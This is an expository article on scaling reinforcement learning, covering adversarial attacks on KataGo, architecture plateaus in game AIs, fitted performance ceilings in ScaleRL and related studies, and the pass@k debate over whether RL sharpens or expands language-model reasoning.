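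The adversary won 97% of its games against a KataGo network that used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs for superhuman play. Based on these games alone, the adversary's Elo rating would be about 600 points above KataGo's. But the adversary's strategy is weak in other respects, and people can easily learn to defend against it, so no single rating can describe both its wins over KataGo and these weaknesses.

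KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions of this kind, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries. One won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of late 2023 at 512 visits, with 6% as much training compute as that network. It used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Another won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even though KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move.

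Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. Human players would hardly notice the difference between many of these attacks, but the network had learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general rule.

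Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer and trained it to professional level. It lost to the same kind of attack, so KataGo's adoption of transformers in 2026 is unlikely to remove the weakness by itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only meets opponents with the same blind spot gets no training signal to correct it. Daliri's Hex agents had a milder form of this problem, and forced opening moves largely fixed it on the 6×6 board. In Go, starting a few tenths of a percent of games from chosen positions has not been enough to fix it.

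### What counts as an architecture's ceiling

Most improvements in these projects involved several changes at once. The comparisons below come closest to isolating a single change. The first two come from a test in which DeepMind trained different networks on the same AlphaGo Zero games.

| Change | Elo gain | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero: residual instead of plain convolutional network | over 600 | The residual network was also deeper |
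| AlphaGo Zero: one network for moves and values instead of two | about 600 | Less computation per position |
| KataGo, day 117: 40 blocks instead of 20 | 158 | Twice the computation per position |
| KataGo: 2020 training methods instead of 2019 ones, both with 15 blocks after 7.5 days | 185 | Some added features, such as support for Japanese rules |
| KataGo: lower learning rate for the 40-block network | 229 | Twelve more days of training and some outside data |
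| Leela: transformer instead of convolutional network | 105 to 112 | Possibly the training games and schedule |

The gains can't be ranked, because they come from different games, rating pools and starting levels, and the earliest changes had the most room for improvement. But they do show that the level at which a network stops improving depends on how its layers are connected, which games it learns from and how its learning rate changes, as well as on its number of parameters or blocks. A plateau is therefore a lower bound on what an architecture can reach. It is good evidence of a size ceiling only if a larger network with the same design and training keeps improving and the smaller one stays at its plateau under several learning-rate schedules.

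By that standard, none of the three clear stalls in these projects came simply from a network that was too small. DeepMind's imitation network stalled because of what it was trained to do, and KataGo's 40-block network stalled because of its learning rate. Three cases are too few to estimate how often stalls can be fixed, and they probably overstate it, since plateaus that nobody breaks get less attention.

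The third case is a Leela self-play run from April 2024, which levelled off with a transformer of 100 million parameters. Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-parameter network only on games the run produced after levelling off, and it became stronger than the old network. It could do so because a 600-node search had improved on the old network's own choice of moves. The new network was nearly twice as large, but they also lowered its learning rate twice near the end of training, by a factor of about 70 in total. To find out which change mattered, someone would have to train another 100-million-parameter network on the same games with the same schedule.

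## ScaleRL: fitted ceilings in language-model training

Khatri and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind with language models, changing one setting at a time. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning runs, fitted a saturating curve to each run, and compared the pass rates at which the curves flatten. They then combined the best settings into a training method called ScaleRL and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many GPU-hours, on older GPUs, for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, one of the first openly described reasoning models.

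The 8B model had already trained on worked solutions, so it could reason in writing when the reinforcement learning began. Khatri and colleagues trained it on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, holding back 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each test problem, and the share of correct answers gave one point on the curve. Each point is based on 16,000 answers, so its sampling error is at most 0.4 percentage points.

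### The curve and its parameters

Khatri and colleagues fitted each run with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours, and R is the pass rate on the held-out problems. R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the fitted asymptote. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The formula is stated for a "fixed model and training data", so A applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. It may change if any of these changes, for example if the model has had more or less pretraining.

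Suppose B = 2, the model starts at a pass rate of 30%, and A is 61%. At Cmid the model has made half of the 31-point gain, so its pass rate is 45.5%. At three times Cmid the denominator is 1 + 1/9, so the model has made 90% of the gain and its pass rate is 57.9%. At ten times Cmid it has made 99% of the gain and its pass rate is 60.7%. The tenfold increase in compute from Cmid adds 15 points, and the next tenfold increase adds 0.3. In general, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 9 times for B = 2 and 81 times for B = 1.

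For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. They left out the start of training, which was about one pass through the problems in most of their experiments, because the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly there before it begins to follow the curve. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours. The points from the second half of the run fell close to the extrapolated curve.

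On that curve, the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added at most about 3 percentage points, whatever the starting pass rate was. The forecast that progress would nearly stop was correct, but most of the flattening was already visible in the data used to make it. A forecast made at 10,000 GPU-hours, when the model had made about half its gain, would have been a harder test.

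Other researchers have since used the same curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits it to the share of problems a model has solved so far, measuring compute by the number of answers generated. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted asymptote by only 1.6%, although the researchers acknowledge that nobody can know the true asymptote.

### The link to Elo ratings

If the model starts at zero and can eventually solve everything, then R₀ = 0 and A = 1. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by C^B gives

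R = C^B / (C^B + Cmid^B).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula for the expected score of a learner with strength C^B against an opponent with fixed strength Cmid^B. The learner's strength grows as a power of its training compute C, as it does in Hex and Connect Four, so its Elo rating rises by 400B points for every tenfold increase in compute. The learner and opponent are equally strong when C equals Cmid.

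A Hex agent on Jones's fitted incline gains 510 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, which corresponds to a B of 510/400, or about 1.28. Against a fixed opponent of middling strength, its win rate would rise from 10% to 90% with a 31-fold increase in compute, and from 90% to 99% with a further 6.6-fold increase. Its Elo rating would rise at the same rate per tenfold increase throughout.

Any learner whose strength follows a power law produces an S-shaped curve of pass rate against the logarithm of compute when its score can't exceed 100%, so the shape is not evidence of a ceiling. Only an asymptote A below 1 indicates a ceiling.

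A change of scale makes the difference visible. The formula can be rearranged as

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B.

With R₀ = 0 and A = 1, the left side of the rearranged formula is the odds of a correct answer, which rise in a straight line indefinitely on logarithmic axes. With A = 0.61, the odds level off at 0.61/0.39, or 1.56 to 1, so the line flattens. Khatri and colleagues used the formula to compare the steepness of runs with similar asymptotes.

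Games can also produce an asymptote below 1. A Hex agent that learns to play perfectly will score 50% against MoHex when they alternate colours, so its curve has A = 0.5. A small network that stops 200 Elo points above its opponent will score at most 76%. In Hex, the solver and the larger networks show which of these has happened, but there is no such reference for a pass rate of 61% on mathematics problems. Rule-based checkers can also lower the pass rate by rejecting correct answers written in a different form, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*.

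### Why B differs from the exponents in games

ScaleRL's standard run has B = 1.92, compared with strength exponents of about 1.3 in Hex and 0.55 in Connect Four. B describes one model during one run, while the game exponents describe the compute frontier, along which the network grows with the budget, so the higher B doesn't mean that language models learn faster. C also leaves out pretraining, as does the training axis of OpenAI's o1 chart, while the games' compute covers all training.

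B also depends on the unit used to measure compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fits the same curve to a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on the 2025 AIME exam. For the same training run, B is 1.71 when compute is measured in GPU-hours and 3.05 when it is measured in training steps. The values differ because answers grow longer during training, so later steps take more GPU time.

Pass rates also differ from match results because they average over problems that the model learns at different times, whereas a match has one opponent. Suppose a test has two equally large groups of problems, both with B = 2, but with midpoints at 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours. Each group's pass rate rises from 10% to 90% over a ninefold range of compute. The average takes a 41-fold range to rise as much, as would a single curve with B of about 1.2. A low B can therefore mean that the problems vary a lot in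 difficulty, even if the model learns each of them quickly.

A performance measure that doesn't saturate avoids some of these problems. Hilton, Tang and Schulman proposed one in 2023 for single agents trained by reinforcement learning, as Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The measure, called intrinsic performance, replaces a score with the minimum compute needed to reach it. If reaching 99% takes twice as much compute as reaching 98%, intrinsic performance doubles between those two scores. Like Elo, it can keep growing when the raw score is close to its maximum.

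To calculate it, researchers have to train models of many sizes on the same task and find which one reaches each score with the least compute. The AlphaZero-style studies did this for small board games. Tan and colleagues say they found no equivalent for large language models, so pass rates remain the usual measure despite their limits.

### What raised the asymptote

Khatri and colleagues began with a baseline similar to DeepSeek's published method and tested changes to it in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The largest gain for which they give figures came from increasing numerical precision. One program generates the answers and another trains the model. Their arithmetic differs slightly, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. The training loss uses the ratio of these probabilities, so small rounding errors distort the updates. The errors are worst in the model's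 last layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the fitted ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61.

Replacing the baseline's loss, DAPO, with CISPO, a loss from the company MiniMax, also raised the asymptote considerably. The model's parameters usually change between the time it writes an answer and the time it trains on it, which can make a word in that answer much more or less probable. DAPO excludes a word in a good answer from the update once its probability has risen past a set limit. CISPO caps the word's weight but keeps it in the update. As Khatri and colleagues raised DAPO's limit, the asymptote increased up to a point and then fell, whereas CISPO gave much the same results over a wide range of caps.

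They also found a higher asymptote when they stopped reusing problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time, and when they left out problems whose 16 answers were all correct or all incorrect.

After fixing the recipe, they varied the scale of training. The table gives the fitted values.

| Run | A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
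| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Three identical runs with the standard settings gave asymptotes that differed by at most ±0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat ±0.02 as the margin of error. The larger model's lead of 0.10 is well outside that margin. A difference of 0.035 is less secure because both values are uncertain. For the larger batch, though, there is evidence besides the asymptote. Its row describes the 100,000-hour run, whose fitted curve ends at a pass rate of at least 0.63, already above the standard run's asymptote.

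The settings that raised A also slowed learning at first. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 93% of its total gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers had made 44% of its own. A developer who compared the two early would probably choose the shorter answers and end up with the weaker model. Large networks in Hex and Connect Four have the same disadvantage at small compute budgets. The batch-size result also resembles Zheng and colleagues' finding that the best batch size in single-player games grew with compute.

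Allowing longer answers lets the model write more during testing as well as training, so the increase from 0.610 to 0.645 includes the effect of extra test-time compute. The Hex frontier excludes this effect because Jones kept the search size fixed.

Scout passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the 8B model's reinforcement learning compute. This is consistent with model size setting the ceiling, but Scout also had different pretraining and a different design, which uses only part of the network for each token. In the board-game studies, every network started from random weights, and researchers could vary size alone.

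### Low ceilings from unstable training

Khatri and colleagues then ran the reverse test, starting from the complete ScaleRL recipe and changing one setting at a time back to its old value. They trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the differences in A disappeared, and every version ended within the ±0.02 margin, including the one with the old last-layer precision, which had seemed to lower A by 0.09 in the earlier test.

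The single changes still affected efficiency. Going back to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the DAPO version would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its gain. Avoiding that extra compute is useful in a large run, but it only brings the model close to the same asymptote sooner.

As training continued in the earlier runs, more and more answers were cut off at the length limit, a problem the full recipe mostly avoids. In the baseline, more than 10% of answers were truncated after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and training became unstable. In runs with the standard batch size, truncation rates of 10–15% typically made performance fall, and it did not recover by itself. Training lasted until about 6,000 GPU-hours with the precision fix and about 7,000 with CISPO. With the full recipe, the 8B model's truncation rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

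This suggests why a setting can matter in one test and not in the other. Several parts of ScaleRL protect against the same instability, so removing one leaves the others in place. The baseline had few of these protections, so adding one made a large difference. If so, the asymptote of 0.52 was a limit of an unstable combination of settings, and it is weak evidence of how much low precision would harm a stable run. The early asymptotes also depend more on extrapolation, because on ScaleRL's own fitted curve a model has made only about 70% of its gain by 4,000 GPU-hours.

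Khatri and colleagues still recommend keeping every part of the recipe, since a part that is redundant in one setting may be needed in another. The precision fix, for example, hardly mattered for the 8B model under the full recipe, but Scout scaled better with it.

Unstable runs make ceilings harder to compare. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also estimates ceilings with fitted S-curves, but some of its runs collapse and don't follow one. For those, it uses the highest score reached before the collapse. This is reasonable, but it compares a measured maximum with extrapolated ones, and a run that collapsed early might have gone much higher if it had been stabilised.

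KataGo's four-week plateau had a similar explanation, since a lower learning rate ended it with the same networks. ScaleRL's value of 0.61 is harder to explain this way. More text, larger batches or another model raised it, but no single change to the recipe lowered it by more than the margin of error, which shows that it doesn't depend on any one part of the recipe. However, the later tests only went back to older settings, so they can't rule out that a new method would take the same 8B model further. By the definition used for board games, 0.61 could still be a recipe ceiling.

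### Tan and colleagues: a power law towards zero errors

As Laber and colleagues note, some studies report pass rates that saturate as reinforcement learning continues, while others report error rates that fall as a power law. The main example of the second kind is the work of Tan and colleagues. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. Their measure is the test loss L, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and they fitted it with

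log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N),

where N is the number of parameters and E(N) sets the starting level. Each model's errors fall in a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope k that depends on its size. They describe that slope by

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N).

A model with N₀ parameters has half of the maximum slope, and beyond that size the slope grows ever more slowly. The formulas explained more than 99% of the variation. They also predicted how quickly the 72B model would learn when fitted only to models of up to 32 billion parameters. The same formulas worked for Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest Llama model reached only about 50% on the test, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model.

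Tan and colleagues call the levelling off of k "saturation", but it differs from ScaleRL's asymptote. Kmax limits how fast a model can improve, but no term in their equation limits how good it can become. If L keeps falling as a power of compute, it approaches zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. Tan and colleagues therefore assume A = 1 in Khatri and colleagues' notation.

Although this equation sets no limit on performance, any practical compute budget does at the measured slopes. With k = 0.1, which is roughly the size of the fitted values, ten times the compute reduces errors by about a fifth, for example from 50% to 40%. Reducing them from 40% to 4% would take 10 billion times as much compute.

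The two studies agree more closely than their equations suggest. When C is much larger than Cmid, Khatri and colleagues' curve becomes R ≈ A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, so the distance to the asymptote shrinks as a power law. Tan and colleagues instead measure the distance to 100%, which is the error rate. On the curve from the worked example, with A = 0.61 and B = 2, the error rate at three times Cmid is falling about as fast as a power law with k = 0.13. Over a short range of compute, the same points can therefore look like a fast approach to a low ceiling or a slow approach to a perfect score.

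The studies also cover different stages of training. Tan and colleagues plot results for up to about 50,000 training problems, while Khatri and colleagues generally begin their fits after about one pass through a collection of similar size. Much of what Tan and colleagues fitted would belong to the stage that Khatri and colleagues leave out, so the lack of a bend in Tan and colleagues' curves doesn't contradict ScaleRL.

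Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their longest run. Using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an asymptote of 1.0, although the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 0.74, and only fits to later data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, gave the right value. The S-curve gave 0.645 from either starting point. The S-curve fit considered only asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0, but the measured pass rates support its result.

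An earlier version of the paper, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), also compares models trained until they stopped improving. Larger models had lower final error rates, though the relation was not a clean power law. These rates were well above zero, which is more consistent with bending curves than with continued straight lines.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a shortage of problems limits learning. They kept the total amount of training constant while shrinking the set of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. A run on a very small set could therefore level off because it has too few problems. Self-play doesn't have this limit in the same form, because the agent keeps producing new games.

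Both studies found that a curve for one set of problems may not hold for others. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, barely helped with code and science questions, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

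### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Later studies often fit something simpler, a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + b · log(C/Cref).

Here b is the slope, and Cref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting pass rate. The line has no asymptote and would eventually pass 100%, so it can only describe part of a run. It approximates the S-curve near its halfway point. If q is the share of the total gain made so far, the slope of the S-curve against the natural logarithm of compute is (A − R₀) · B · q(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½ and changes little nearby.

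In the worked example, a straight line drawn from half of Cmid to twice Cmid differs from the S-curve by about half a percentage point, roughly the sampling error of one of Khatri and colleagues' data points. The model makes 60% of its total gain over that fourfold range of compute, so a researcher could observe that much improvement and see no sign of the asymptote.

Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to their chess models' results because their runs were too short to determine the ceiling A, and reaching the plateau with every model would have taken far more compute. They mainly wanted to know how the slope depends on pretraining, and a line is enough for that as long as the runs are at a comparable stage. Near the start or the plateau, the fitted slope is too low and harder to predict.

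According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Meta also reported that its Muse Spark model's scores on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a similar linear trend for competitive programming, but between accuracy and the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens, which increases during training. A plot against reasoning tokens can help a developer compare recipes early, but it doesn't show how much training compute each gain required.

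*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested the two curves directly on two training runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other used the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The paper fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added coding problems flattened, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

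The two runs used the same starting model and learning algorithm, so changing the training problems was enough to change which curve gave the better forecast. The model trained with coding problems was also better at mathematics, scoring 46% on the 2024 AIME exam at step 200, compared with 33% for the model trained on mathematics alone. Its performance had flattened by then, but the mathematics-only run, which was still following the straight line, had not yet reached that level.

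## The pretrained start: does it set the ceiling?

AlphaZero-style agents start without a pretrained model, but the ScaleRL model had learned from text and worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. Its fitted asymptote of 0.61 may therefore depend as much on those earlier stages as on the RL recipe.

The view that RL only makes existing solutions more likely is often called sharpening. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes this view of RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), arguing that it mainly reweights what the model already samples unless training brings in solutions from outside. If RL only sharpens, it can at best make a model reliable on problems the model could already solve given many attempts. The opposing view is that RL also adds solutions, in which case that limit can rise during training.

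No solution is strictly new to a language model, because the model gives every possible text some probability, just as AlphaZero's untrained network gives some probability to every legal move. But training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces it. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly one time in 1,000. With 16 answers per problem, it has a 1.6% chance of getting at least one right each time the problem comes up, so a long run over many such problems will find some solutions to reinforce. At one time in a billion, it will practically never find any. AlphaZero largely avoids this difficulty because self-play produces wins from the first game.

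### What pass@k measures

The usual test compares models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model answers one problem correctly with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark score averages this over all problems, and the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose a test has two problems and the starting model solves each of them 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. RL then raises the success rate on the first problem to 80% and lowers it on the second to zero. The trained model has a pass@1 of 40% but can't get above 50% with any number of attempts.

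Researchers usually draw more than k samples per problem. If c of n samples are correct, they estimate pass@k as the share of all sets of k samples that contain a correct answer, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When k equals n, there is only one set, so a problem counts as solved if any sample is correct and unsolved otherwise. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve is therefore its noisiest part, and the dispute depends on that part.

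### Starting models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four starting models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained by RL. The trained models were better at k = 1, but once k reached the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on all six benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two models with especially strong results on the 2024 AIME exam showed the same reversal, although RL had put them nearly 30 points ahead at first. The curves for programming and visual mathematics were similar.

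In one of Yue and colleagues' own runs, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. One possible reason is that the trained model varies its answers less. They tested this by sampling from it more randomly, until its output was as varied as the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss.

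They also used perplexity to check whether the starting model could have written the trained model's answers. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word of a text. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the starting model, about as low as that model's own more typical answers. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it covers only two AIME problems, and because perplexity averages over the whole text and so can miss a single improbable idea. In a 1,000-word solution, one word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises perplexity by less than 1% compared with a word the model was certain of.

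If the starting model does set a ceiling, these runs stopped well short of it. Yue and colleagues took the starting model's pass@256 as the upper bound and measured how far the trained model's pass@1 fell below it. Six RL algorithms all ended 42.6 to 43.9 points short on problems like those in training. Some of the gap may come from lucky guesses in 256 attempts, but a plateau in the pass rate needn't mean that RL has reached the limit of what the starting model could do.

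Training on written solutions took a starting model further than RL did. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, and its pass@k was well above the starting model's at every k tested. The network was therefore capable of more than it had achieved through RL. In the terms used for board games, RL had reached a recipe ceiling rather than a size ceiling, though the other recipe needed a stronger model to write the solutions.

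### Lucky answers and unseen ones

A checker that looks only at the final answer accepts lucky guesses as well as sound solutions, and lucky guesses matter more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, but wrong reasoning often ends in a plausible small number. Lucky guesses also help whichever model varies its answers more, usually the starting model, so they can make RL appear to narrow coverage more than it does.

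Yue and colleagues checked this by hand, reading the correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of its 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 for the starting model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained one. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of these rare successes, though the AIME samples are tiny. Guessing probably doesn't explain the programming results either, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which grading the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison of coverage between starting and trained models.

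The opposite error is to conclude that a model can't solve a problem because none of its sampled answers were correct. After 1,024 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence. RL could find and reinforce a solution at that rate, because a model may write more than a million answers during training. A rise from zero to some successes in 1,024 attempts could therefore mean either that RL gave the model a new ability or that it reinforced a solution the model could already produce on rare occasions.

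### Wider coverage after longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would widen coverage. *ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025), reports that prolonged training widens it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its starting model on several puzzles, including graph colouring, which requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour.

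On one set of these puzzles, the starting model solved 14% in a single attempt and all of them within 64 attempts. The ProRL model solved all of them on the first attempt, so training had made an existing ability reliable. On another set, labelled as having 20 points per network, the starting model's pass@4 was only 0.1%, while the ProRL model solved 88% in one attempt. *The Invisible Leash* calls this expansion. A pass@4 of 0.1% corresponds to about one success in 4,000 attempts, so the success rate rose roughly 3,500-fold. The result could also be described as sharpening, since the starting model could already solve some of these puzzles, though too rarely for most users to see a solution.

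Total coverage can also hide gains when losses offset them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. A noticeable share of the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, both among mathematics problems like those in the training set and on a separate benchmark. But the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training went on, so overall pass@256 didn't show the gain. If this pattern is common, a falling pass@256 is evidence of forgetting, but little evidence about whether the model has also learned to solve new problems.

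Ordinary RL learns nothing from the hardest problems, where every sampled answer is wrong. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to address this on five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL lowered the models' average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 points. Their method samples 256 answers per problem to find problems at the edge of each model's ability, trains the model on a teacher's solutions to about twenty of these problems, and continues with RL. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the starting models.

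This partly fits the sharpening reading, because the missing solutions came from outside. But twenty worked examples per round are unlikely to have contained much mathematics that was new to the models. The teacher's solutions included checks and alternative approaches, so they may have taught the models a way of working that let them use knowledge they already had. If so, pass@256 before training underestimates what a starting model can learn to do.

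### Qwen and Gemma before and after 200 steps

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* measured coverage on a wider range of tasks. The researchers gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and Qwen3-14B-Base the same 200 steps of mathematics training, then compared each model with its starting version by drawing 1,024 answers to every test problem. The table gives percentages before and after RL.

| Test | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
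|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
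| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

In mathematics, pass@1 rose in all six comparisons and pass@1024 fell in five. But the AIME changes in pass@1024 depend on very few correct answers. Qwen's drop on the 2024 exam comes from two questions, one of which the starting model had answered correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Its rise on the 2025 exam also comes from two questions, one of which the trained model answered correctly 24 times and the other once. By the paper's own test, chance could easily explain either change.

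GPQA is even less informative at this end of the curve, because its questions are multiple choice with four options. Random guessing would get 99% of them right at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91% for Qwen before training and 84% after. A lower pass@k here mostly means the model keeps choosing the same option.

The BoxNet result is harder to dismiss. The task is to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, and neither model was trained on it during RL. Qwen's pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% in the run with added programming problems. Gemma failed one particular puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training, then solved it in 749 of 1,024 afterwards. Even if its original success rate on that puzzle was at the 0.29% upper limit, RL on mathematics multiplied it by about 250. Gemma's overall pass@1 on BoxNet still fell, because it became less reliable on puzzles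 it could already solve.

Training can also remove a solution that was common. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, sometimes by sorting the list first. After RL on mathematics and programming, the model failed every time because its programs ran too slowly. The same trained model solved another problem 74 times, while the starting model never did. Overall, the trained model gained 12 programming problems and lost 22, although its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

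### Fewer strategies, including some unseen ones

To see how RL had changed the solutions, the experimenters compared 16 answers Qwen gave before RL with 16 it gave afterward, on each of 240 questions. A language model described the main strategy of each answer and grouped answers that used the same one, without being told which model had written them. A second language model checked the results. Two answers counted as using different strategies if, say, one simplified a formula and the other searched through all the cases. A strategy didn't have to be correct to count.

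The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, which fits the sharpening reading. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers. In one programming problem, all 16 answers from the starting model compared positions in a text pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 from the trained model used a faster binary search.

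That 12.7% may include strategies the starting model already had, because a strategy it uses in 5% of its answers will be missing from a batch of 16 answers 44% of the time. A second batch of 16 answers from the starting model would also include some strategies absent from the first. A better measure of change would be how far the 12.7% exceeds the percentage found in that second batch.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* explains these results with a mathematical model in which reweighting alone can either widen or narrow coverage. Given a problem x, the language model first chooses a strategy z and then writes an answer y:

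π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

RL favours strategies that work on the training problems. How far this carries over to a new problem depends on how similar the network considers it to each training problem. In the long run, the model uses only the most favoured strategies and keeps their original proportions. If carrying out a valid strategy always gives a correct answer, the success rate on the new problem becomes

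P(correct after RL) = P₀(favoured and valid) / P₀(favoured),

where P₀ is the starting model's probability of choosing such a strategy.

Suppose the starting model chooses strategy A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and only C solves the problem. Its pass@100 is 63%. If training favours B and C, the probability of C rises to 10% and pass@100 to nearly 100%. If training favours only A, both fall to zero. The large changes in pass@k come from problems like this one, where the starting model succeeds about once in k attempts. Pass@1 depends mostly on common successes, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

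The result depends on strong assumptions. All problems share a fixed list of strategies, and the network's internal description of each problem doesn't change during training. The descriptions of the training problems are independent of one another, and the network can learn every training answer perfectly. The formula also needs a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, the theory predicts collapse onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Yue and colleagues' experiment gives little support for the idea that the penalty protects against this collapse, because adding a penalty of this kind left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

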